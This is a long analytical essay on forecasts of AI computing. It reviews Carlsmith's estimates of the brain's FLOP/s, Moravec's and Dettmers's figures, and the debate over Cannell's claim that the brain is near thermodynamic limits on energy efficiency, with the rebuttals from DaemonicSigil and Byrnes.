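Moravec replied that supercomputers had been out of reach and that the substitutes had been disappointing. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but because the processors communicated slowly, he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop computer provided 20. Concentrating all the equipment in 1 per cent of the laboratories would have given each of them a hundred times the computing power, equal to about seven years of progress, but he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90 per cent. On knowledge, he believed that his colleagues had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only conscious reasoning. He thought most human intelligence was unconscious and needed both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

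Hanson noticed that this reply partly conceded the point. Even after a 90 per cent cut, he argued, the chosen laboratories would each have had ten times as much computing, so he asked whether Moravec favoured the plan. He also asked whether faster hardware alone would produce those terabytes of knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if someone gave a few researchers enormous computers overnight, but under existing conditions, he wrote, "I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI."

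A few days later Moravec offered a model in which a researcher and a computer each cost $100,000 a year, the computer starts at 100 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers reach 100 million MIPS, and full AI, in year 20. Dismissing half of them and spending the savings on hardware moves the date to year 19. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have the hardware in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. Hanson answered that the model left out the points in dispute, which were how many trials the work needs and how the rate of successful trials depends on people and on machines. Without these, he argued, and if adding workers never made them less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

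Hanson was right about the model, which assumes that AI arrives when the hardware does, but Moravec's broader claim has held up better than his critics expected. Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had aimed for very fast logical inference and achieved little, and listed common-sense knowledge among the problems that speed would not solve. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most of the field believed. Since then, the most capable systems have come from developers who greatly increased the computing they used, and the models learned much of their general knowledge from training text instead of hand-built databases.

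Software has nevertheless contributed much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Measured in doublings, hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year can account for only about a quarter of a 5-fold fall, and less of a 10-fold fall. Better algorithms, smaller models and competition between sellers must explain the rest. A forecast based on hardware prices alone would therefore be badly wrong about the cost of running a model of a given ability.

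In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman defended giving computing the most weight in a forecast. He argued that computing has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, and that cheap computing also improves software because researchers can run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy replied that no amount of computing would let a chatbot from the 1960s compete with GPT-3. To reconcile the two views, Mark Xu suggested that each method improves with more computing up to some limit, and that a new method mostly raises the limit. More computing would then keep helping only while researchers keep finding new methods.

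Christiano's chess comparison fits this account. Better software would have cut the cost of reaching the standard of the 1995 champion by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of well over 1,000. For the standard of 2015, software would have helped more than hardware, because the old programs could hardly use the additional computing. Moravec's curve could be extrapolated to the 2020s, but it did not show whether anyone would have found a program by then that could use 100 million MIPS.

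## Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing the brain does

Moravec put the brain's computing power at 10¹⁴ operations a second and Kurzweil put it at 10¹⁶, and that difference largely determined whose predicted dates for hardware to match the brain came true. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher with a background in philosophy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the fullest attempt to settle the figure in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

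Those two figures differ by a factor of a million. Epoch AI has found that the price-performance of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, and at that rate a millionfold improvement would take about 34 years. Carlsmith describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations and adds that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

### "Enough" and "required"

Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to explain why the two conclusions are worded differently. Suppose a town has one steel bridge, and an engineer wants to know whether there are enough bricks to build another. The engineer could calculate how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, say 100,000. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, researchers can use the brain to show that a certain amount of computing is enough for everything a brain does, but not to find the smallest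 amount that would be enough.

Some tasks clearly need very little computing. A person might take 100 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers on paper. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10¹⁷ operations, while a chip needs only one. Paul Christiano, who advised on the project, expected that for at least some other tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the amount of computing the brain does is a fair guide to the minimum needed for the full range of human tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

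If a neuron is very complicated, an exact copy of it would take a lot of computation. But to show that a machine *requires* as much as 10²¹ FLOP/s, someone would also have to rule out every way of reproducing the neuron's contribution with less computation.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The hard part is deciding which details matter. He reasons that processes inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals it sends to other cells. A model that reproduces every cell's signals would therefore perform as the brain does, even if it left out most of the chemistry. The best-understood signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so he starts by counting those and allowing a number of operations for each.

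| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOPs per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |

The last factor contributes two of the four orders of magnitude in the spread and is the hardest to narrow. Better microscopes and recordings could improve estimates of the first two factors, but the third depends on which properties of a synapse matter to the brain's performance, and nobody has a theory that settles this.

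Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than most earlier forecasters did. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but each spike uses energy, and the brain's supply is limited. A study Carlsmith relies on, Lennie (2003), used this limit to estimate that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. Direct recordings often give higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

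This correction removes most of the disagreement between Moravec and Kurzweil. In 1999 Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations a second. If that is replaced with one spike a second, his method gives 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's figure.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest view of a synapse, in which a spike only shifts the receiving cell's voltage by a set amount. A computer can represent that with one addition, which need not be precise. Most of the estimates that Carlsmith collected put a synapse's strength at less than 5 bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate. The high figure of 100 allows for effects that this view leaves out. The voltage changes over some 20 milliseconds as ion channels in the receiving cell open and close, and the engineer Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOPs per spike to reproduce the shape of that change. The other 60 are a margin for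 effects that neuroscientists understand less well, such as the randomness with which synapses release their chemicals.

The assumption that a synapse needs no operations while it waits for a spike matters more to the calculation than any of the three factors. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per synapse per step, the total would be 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before any allowance for complications. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed to update idle synapses is an engineering problem and not part of what the brain achieves. That seems right for synapses whose strength stays fixed between spikes, but less certain for those whose strength is still changing.

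### Firing, learning and the other signals

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so this cost might look negligible. But a simulation may have to check each neuron 1,000 times a second, while a synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, and the two differences roughly cancel out. The cost then depends on how the programmer represents a neuron:

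| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron | For 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The simple unit in AI models, which adds its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's model, a pair of equations that reproduces many firing patterns | 13 every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

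Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary. His evidence includes experiments in which simple models predicted between 60 and 82 per cent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. But the experimenters worked on cells in a dish and injected current straight into the cell body. This bypassed the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most of a neuron's inputs, where much of the suspected complexity lies.

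Learning is more uncertain still, since nobody knows what rule the brain uses. A traditional rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it joins, takes about 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. The method that developers use to train AI models roughly doubles the computing needed to run the network. Some more elaborate methods would need vastly more, but Carlsmith found nobody who thought the brain used them. Many of the physical changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, which carry synapses, appeared or disappeared over two weeks, so even a large calculation for each such event would add little. Carlsmith allows the same 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning as for transmission.

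Some of the brain's other means of signalling clearly affect behaviour. Neurons release small proteins that drift through the fluid between cells, but a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can respond to individual synapses, but they are only about as numerous as neurons. Even if each one needed as much computing as a neuron, they would only double the total, and by one estimate each uses about 3 per cent of a neuron's energy. Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to dismiss, because a simulation might have to update them at every time step. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as secondary, and he admits that this view may reflect the limits of their instruments.

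The budgets for transmission, firing and learning are all about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but they don't independently confirm one another. Carlsmith writes that he started with one FLOP per spike, added a margin of one or two orders of magnitude, and observed that various models of firing and learning fit within it.

He also tested the method on a machine whose computing power is known. NVIDIA's V100, a chip of the late 2010s, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock ticks a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It can actually perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times fewer, because each useful operation takes many transistors. The same may be true of neurons. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent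 ways, so a program might be able to track those ten quantities and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith would have investigated this first if he had more time, and it is one reason he finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger than those for higher ones.

### Working backwards from an image classifier

The functional method takes a task that computers can already do, as Moravec did with the retina, and scales up the computing it needs to the whole brain. This avoids deciding which parts of a neuron matter. But newer artificial networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and scaling these up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Researchers built those networks for small images and a few cells at a time, so nobody knows how the computing needed would grow for the million cells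 that supply the optic nerve.

The method can also start from the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes send. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and takes 10⁹ FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the program would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up. His middle estimate then proceeds as follows:

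- 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100, to make the program as good as a person = 10¹² FLOP/s
- the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, and 1 per cent of its capacity goes to this task, which makes 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain
- 10¹² ÷ 0.01 to 0.1 per cent = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain

The factor of 100 and the 1 per cent share are guesses that Carlsmith calls "very made-up". Different guesses move the result anywhere from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He had no good way to choose the share, because the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and nobody has measured how it divides its capacity among them. The exercise can still show how extreme the assumptions must be to reach much higher numbers. For a total well above 10¹⁷, the program would have to do only about a thousandth of the computing done by 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex. That is possible,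 but it would make the cortex surprisingly inefficient, even allowing for the program's mistakes that people do not make.

The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to estimate an upper bound on its computing. Carlsmith calculates that even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOPs a second. This is not a strict upper bound, because a brain need not compute with ordinary FLOPs.

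### Estimating from communication

The fourth method uses the rate at which information moves around the brain. In a large computer, the arithmetic circuits are often idle until data arrives, so a machine that matched the brain's arithmetic but moved data more slowly might still perform worse. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) compares brains and computers using a benchmark that measures "traversed edges per second" (TEPS). The computer builds a large network of points joined by links, called edges, and searches through it. Its score is the number of edges it follows each second.

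Grace estimated the brain's score on the benchmark by treating the brain as a network, in which a spike crossing a synapse resembles a step along an edge. She multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and got 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Sequoia, the supercomputer that then held the record, scored 2.3 × 10¹³. By this measure the brain was between about equal to the best machine of 2015 and about thirty times as powerful. Renting that much communication would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. She guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring it down to $100 an hour, the wage of a well-paid professional, between about 2022 and 2029.

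To convert the result to FLOP/s, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* compares FLOP/s with edges traversed per second in eight supercomputers and finds a fairly steady ratio of about 530 to 1. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 0.9 × 10¹⁶ to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

This range overlaps the upper end of Carlsmith's and extends to about three times his highest figure, but both calculations start from the same evidence about the brain, the number of synapses multiplied by their firing rate. Carlsmith then allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, while AI Impacts in effect allows 530, a number that comes from the balance between computation and communication in supercomputers. Engineers chose that balance to suit physics simulations and other scientific work. There is no obvious reason why evolution should have arrived at it too, and AI Impacts did not investigate whether it had. The communication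 estimate is more useful than the conversion because it compares brains and machines on a task that both perform.

Christiano's version of the method gives a much lower result. He roughly estimated how much information the brain moves over various distances and judged that a single V100 does at least as well. The brain's computing power might then be no greater than the chip's, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. This differs from the AI Impacts estimate by a factor of at least 90, and possibly more than 3,000. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

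### The case for 10²¹

The best evidence for a much higher figure concerns single neurons. Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but they can also produce their own spikes, and the effect of one input can depend on which others arrive nearby at the same moment. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), whose work Carlsmith discusses at length, measured this complexity by testing how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one cell.

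They took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from the cortex, supplied random inputs at its 1,278 synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage and predicted its spikes accurately. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on the local voltage and lasts a relatively long time. When the team removed it from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

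The seven-layer network needs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions to model each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Modeling 10¹¹ neurons this way would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith takes the result seriously but doubts that it shows how much computing the brain needs. Beniaguev and colleagues themselves expected that a smaller network might do as well. They also required their network to reproduce the exact voltage and the timing of every spike, which may be more detail than the brain's performance depends on. The computing needed to predict a system is also not the same as the computing the system can do. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't be used as one.

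The computing needed to imitate a neuron depends on the method of imitation as well as on the cell. In the experiment, the artificial network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated. An estimate for the whole brain based on the detailed model would have been roughly 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and would have had to be lowered by three orders of magnitude when the network appeared, although nothing about neurons had changed.

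Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test: teaching a living pyramidal neuron a task that normally takes a network of this size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that simple models leave out most of what a neuron can do. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, had reached almost the same total by another route in a blog post of 2015. He argued that dendritic spikes make each neuron similar to a whole convolutional network, the type of AI model then in use for recognising images. His estimate multiplies six quantities:

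- 86 billion neurons
- × 200 time steps a second
- × 10,000 synapses per neuron
- × 5 recent time steps for each synapse
- × 250 dendritic branches per neuron
- × 5 recent time steps for each branch
- = 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

Dettmers considered this estimate a lower bound, because it leaves out the proteins and genes that alter a neuron's behaviour, the glia, and all the computing needed for learning. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a benchmark chosen to resemble practical work, so performance would have to double 21 more times to match the estimate. He gave dates of 2037, 2053 and 2078 for different rates of progress, and thought 2078 the most realistic because the connections between processors were improving slowly. The 2037 date requires performance to double every year, which is faster than Moore's law as usually stated.

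The multiplication is the weak part of the argument. Multiplying synapses by branches counts a separate operation for every pairing of the two, although each synapse sits on only one branch and most other branches never process its input directly. A program could add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branches, so the operations for the two steps would be added instead of multiplied. Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, similarly argued to Carlsmith that because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of points at which inputs can combine in complicated ways cannot exceed the number of inputs. In Carlsmith's illustration, a simple neuron with 1,000 inputs requires 1,010 FLOPs per step, and one that first processes them in ten separate groups requires 1,120.

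The two factors of five are also unnecessary. A program that keeps a running record of the neuron's state does not have to go back over the last five time steps for every synapse and branch. Most synapses are idle at any moment, and skipping them saves roughly another factor of ten. Without the pairings, the repeated history and the idle synapses, the total falls by a factor of about 60,000, to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This is still not a good estimate of the brain, because it keeps Dettmers's other assumptions, including 860 trillion synapses, when his own post gives a total of 10 trillion. But it shows that his figure comes mostly from how he combined the numbers, and hardly at all from the discovery of dendritic spikes.

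Dettmers argued more generally that it is naive to expect engineers to do the brain's work with less computing than the brain uses. Brains need so much energy that our ancestors could support theirs only by cooking, and evolution strongly favours efficiency in such an organ. But evolution favoured saving energy and materials in living cells, which is different from minimising the number of operations on a digital chip. In crabs and lobsters, a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach produces the rhythm that drives the animal's muscles. Carlsmith suggests that a program could generate such a rhythm directly, without modelling neurons. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told him that its complicated chemistry helps it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most computer models cannot do. Much of the biology may be a roundabout way of doing something simple, but a simple replacement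 can lack abilities that nobody thought to test.

### Whether a brain computes at all

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects more fundamentally that computation may be the wrong description of what a brain does. If so, a figure in FLOP/s would describe a program written to imitate the brain rather than any property of the brain itself.

This objection weakens Carlsmith's estimate less than most others, because he assumes only that a powerful enough computer could produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs, not that neurons perform anything like arithmetic. He then asks how much arithmetic the computer would need. AI models already write essays and prove theorems, so the assumption holds at least for many tasks.

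But the objection does weaken the mechanistic method, which requires researchers to judge which biological events carry the computation. If computation is the wrong description, they may be counting the wrong events. In 2017, Jonas and Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience by applying them to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor whose design is completely known. As Carlsmith reports, they found interesting patterns but could not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. If researchers cannot work out how a simple chip works from perfect recordings, they have no strong grounds for confidence about which features of a synapse matter.

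The objection also applies to the phrase "brain-equivalent", so Carlsmith avoids claiming that any number of FLOP/s is equivalent to a brain. The word could refer to the least computing needed to do the same tasks as a brain, the least needed to do them in a brain-like way, or the least for which engineers could find the software. These amounts could differ by orders of magnitude.

### How many brains a chip is worth

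People who use the estimate usually reduce it to one number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (January 2026) uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (May 2026) uses 10¹⁶. Both are defensible, since the first is the middle of Carlsmith's range in orders of magnitude and the second is well inside it. But the choice between them changes every count of artificial brains by a factor of ten.

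The table applies the whole range to current hardware. NVIDIA's Rubin chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the company's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 of them. The last column uses Epoch AI's count of all the AI chips that companies had bought by early 2026, equivalent to 15 million of NVIDIA's older H100s.

| FLOP/s assumed for one brain | Brains per Rubin chip | Brains per 40,000-chip data centre | Brains in all AI chips bought by early 2026 |
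|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 400 | 16 million | 1.5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 4 | 160,000 | 15 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.4 | 16,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.04 | 1,600 | 150,000 |
| 10²¹ | 0.000004 | 0.16 | 15 |

A single chip therefore already matches the brain if Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ is enough, but it would need to be 25 times faster to reach the top of his main range. The uncertainty matters much less for a large data centre, which exceeds one brain by a factor of more than a thousand anywhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. Seven such data centres together would reach even Dettmers's figure, at least at their theoretical top speed.

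Like Carlsmith's estimate, these counts assume that memory and communication keep up with the arithmetic, which they do not on current chips. If a program fetches one 8-bit number for every spike at a synapse, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second require 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second. Rubin's memory supplies about 20 terabytes a second, enough for two brains at the low end of that range and a fiftieth of a brain at the high end. Storage is even scarcer. The whole data centre does enough arithmetic for 160,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, but it could hold the synaptic strengths of only 20 to 200 different brains. Many copies of one brain could share a single stored set of strengths until each began to learn separately.

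## Cannell's claim that the brain is near the limits of energy efficiency

Estimates of how many brains a chip equals leave out how much power each uses. NVIDIA's Rubin chip draws about 2,300 watts and a brain about 20. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argued in an essay that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency that any conventional computer of its size could reach. If he is right, hardware that matches the brain will have little room to improve and will have to be built much like a brain. The essay led to a public debate in 2023, with prizes for the best technical arguments. His main critics agreed that big improvements to chips would be hard to make, but denied that physics rules them out.

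### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has an unavoidable cost. Imagine a particle that can sit in either of two hollows, where the left one means 0 and the right one means 1. To erase the bit, a machine has to put the particle in the left hollow wherever it started, so two possible starting states lead to one final state. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states to shrink, and the surroundings have to make up the difference by taking in heat. Landauer's principle gives the smallest amount:

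E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. A watt is one joule a second, so for a brain at body temperature:

- 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 = about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit
- 20 watts ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules = about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second

This amount of heat is so small that nobody measured it until 2012, when physicists trapped a tiny bead in a double well made by a laser and tracked it as it flipped from one side to the other (Johnston, 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*).

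The principle applies only to erasure. A computer that adds two 8-bit numbers, keeps an 8-bit result and discards the originals erases eight bits and must release at least eight times the minimum. A reversible computer, which would keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in theory avoid releasing most of this energy, but nobody has built a practical one. The physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 23, 2020* (2020), reported that most of his colleagues regard the idea as a non-starter.

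If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, its 20 watts would supply enough energy for nearly seven million erasures per operation, far more than a low-precision calculation needs. Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison in 2021, based on the thousands of ions a neuron pumps across its membrane for each spike, and put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit. Jess Riedel, another physicist, also thought it very unlikely that the brain was anywhere near the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel gave the example of biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

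### Where the brain's energy goes

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, used energy to estimate the brain's computing power long before this debate. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, looked at the cost of moving a signal. Many axons have a fatty coating with gaps about a millimetre apart, called nodes of Ranvier, and a spike jumps from one gap to the next. Each jump discharges the membrane, which the cell then has to recharge like a small capacitor. The calculation runs as follows:

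- capacitance of one gap and the coated stretch beside it: 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads
- change in voltage: 0.11 volts
- energy per jump: ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² = about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules
- 10 watts ÷ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules = 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second

Merkle used 10 watts because he assumed that much of the brain's 25-watt supply does no useful computing. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he also needed the distance between synapses along a signal's path. People recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, during which a signal travels about 100 millimetres and crosses at most 100 synapses, at a millisecond each. That gives one synapse per millimetre, or one operation per jump. Merkle combined this estimate with a count of synapses and a retina estimate like Moravec's, and concluded that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. The conversion from jumps to synapses is rough, because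 it assumes that one fast visual task is typical of all the brain's wiring.

In a more recent study of the human cortex, the neuroscientists William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) estimated that communication takes an even larger share of the energy. They put computation, in which neurons combine their inputs, at 0.1 watts, and long-distance communication, in which they send spikes and release transmitter, at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. This fits Cannell's view that wiring dominates the energy use of any large computer. But they also found that neurons compute about 10⁸ times less efficiently than the physical ideal, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that the brain is near the limits of energy efficiency, unless the physical ideal is the wrong standard.

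### Why Cannell uses a higher minimum

Cannell argues that Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2 per bit is the wrong standard, because a bit represented by so little energy is useless: heat will flip it about half the time. The chance of an error falls exponentially as the energy rises, and he takes about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) as the energy needed for a reliable switch, some 50 times Landauer's minimum.

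He then applies the same price to wires. In his model a wire is a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and every tile has to pass the bit to the next and dissipate about an electronvolt in doing so. Sending one bit one millimetre therefore costs about 10⁻¹³ joules, which is close to what engineers measure in real chips. The brain contains about a billion metres of axons and dendrites, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. If each stretch carries ten bits a second, the minimum is

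10 × 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt

or about 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable.

Cannell estimates the energy needed by synapses separately, treating each synapse as an analog multiplier that represents a number by the amount of charge that flows. Random noise makes that amount imprecise, and each extra bit of precision requires four times as many charged particles. An 8-bit multiplication needs about 100,000 particles at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, that comes to 0.1 to 1 watt. Wiring and synapses together then need at most about 2 watts, while Cannell puts the brain's actual use at around 10 watts.

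His comparison with GPUs depends on where each system keeps its memory. Synapses store their own strengths, so the brain only has to transmit the outputs of its neurons, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. A GPU keeps its weights in separate memory chips about 3 centimetres away. Reading 10¹⁵ bits, roughly what a brain's synapses hold, over that distance would take 3,000 joules by his wire estimate. Doing so 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

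Cannell also explains the brain's slowness as a way of saving energy. A machine with as many synapses as a brain, each storing and multiplying, would need about 10 watts at a thousand steps a second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. For the same power, an engineer can build a large, slow memory or a small, fast one. Cannell thinks a learning system gains more from the large memory because it has to store its experience.

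### Brain-like hardware and a slower takeoff

If energy limits are this tight, chip designers have to put memory and processing together, keep connections short and let most of the machine run slowly. Cannell concludes that AI hardware will come to resemble the brain, and that the most economical AI systems will also learn much as the brain does, through something like an education.

Cannell also thinks that because the brain is already near the limit, matching it will use up most of the available hardware improvement. He therefore expects rapid but fairly continuous change, leading to a transformation around 2048. Some writers instead expect a fast "takeoff", in which an AI system improves its own software and hardware and leaves human ability far behind within days or months. If the brain were a million times less efficient than a practical computer could be, engineers could still improve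 hardware by about six orders of magnitude after machines matched people. That would take perhaps twenty years at the pace of recent decades, but AI researchers might do it much faster.

The claim about energy is not enough to support the inference about takeoff, because an AI system could also become more capable through better software or more chips. Cannell believes that the brain's algorithms are efficient too, but he admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative". For vision, he can point to how few steps the brain takes to recognize what the eye sees, and to artificial networks that develop features like those in the visual cortex. He has no comparable evidence for scientific reasoning or planning.

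On the number of chips, Cannell answered in 2023 that NVIDIA did not yet make a million high-end GPUs a year and that even a tenfold increase would take time. It took only a few years. By early 2026 companies had bought AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million of NVIDIA's H100s. Growth at that rate is too slow for a takeoff within days, but fast enough that a limit on each chip's efficiency need not slow progress much.

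### Reliable erasure does not have to cost an electronvolt

In the longest reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil accepts that holding a bit steady against heat takes a lot of energy. But a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, just as lowering a weight can return the work done in lifting it. Only kT ln 2 has to escape as heat, however reliable the machine is. The analog calculation has a similar weakness, because a computer doesn't have to multiply with noisy quantities of charge. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally at less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version.

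Cannell replied that he had meant his claim to apply only to conventional computers, which, like the brain, throw away the energy of each bit. He agreed that he should have stated this qualification more consistently. The qualification matters because a limit on one way of building computers is much weaker than a law of physics.

The two continued their discussion in the comments on *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit*, where DaemonicSigil described how to erase a bit reliably with little energy by lowering the barrier between its two states, then raising the energy of the unwanted state slowly enough for the particle to leave it. Cannell objected that moving the barrier is itself an operation on a bit, so its energy must be counted too. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way whatever the bit was, so it produces no new information to erase.

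Mike Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whom Cannell had cited in support, then joined the discussion. He said that his statements about one electronvolt concerned conventional designs that discard the signal energy, and that more complicated methods could in theory come closer to kT ln 2. He added that these methods take longer, and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run their control mechanisms. DaemonicSigil was therefore right about the physics, although Cannell's claim may still hold for every computer built in the next few decades.

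### Wires that beat the limit

The model of wires did worse. Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that moving a bit does not erase it, so physics sets no minimum energy per millimetre. For example, the digital information stored on Earth travels around the sun each year using almost no energy. Byrnes also rejected the idea that a bit is copied from tile to tile along a wire. When the voltage rises at one end of a short wire, it rises at almost the same time along the whole wire, so there are no separate copies to erase.

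A chip uses energy to charge and discharge the wire, and this energy grows with the square of the voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both because it is much simpler. Since the ratio between the two voltages is roughly a thousand, using the lower voltage in the wire could reduce this energy about a millionfold. To do this, engineers would need either billions of microscopic converters that raise the voltage at each transistor, or a new kind of switch that works at very low voltage, such as a tiny mechanical relay. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this in the laboratory, but Byrnes did not expect it in commercial chips soon.

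Cannell's strongest evidence was that his model predicted the energy use of real wires. He also used it to calculate how much charge a wire holds per metre. The result was close to the accepted value, and he thought a coincidence was almost impossible. Byrnes showed that the standard theory predicts similar losses at 500 millivolts, so the match with real wires is not evidence for Cannell's model over the standard theory.

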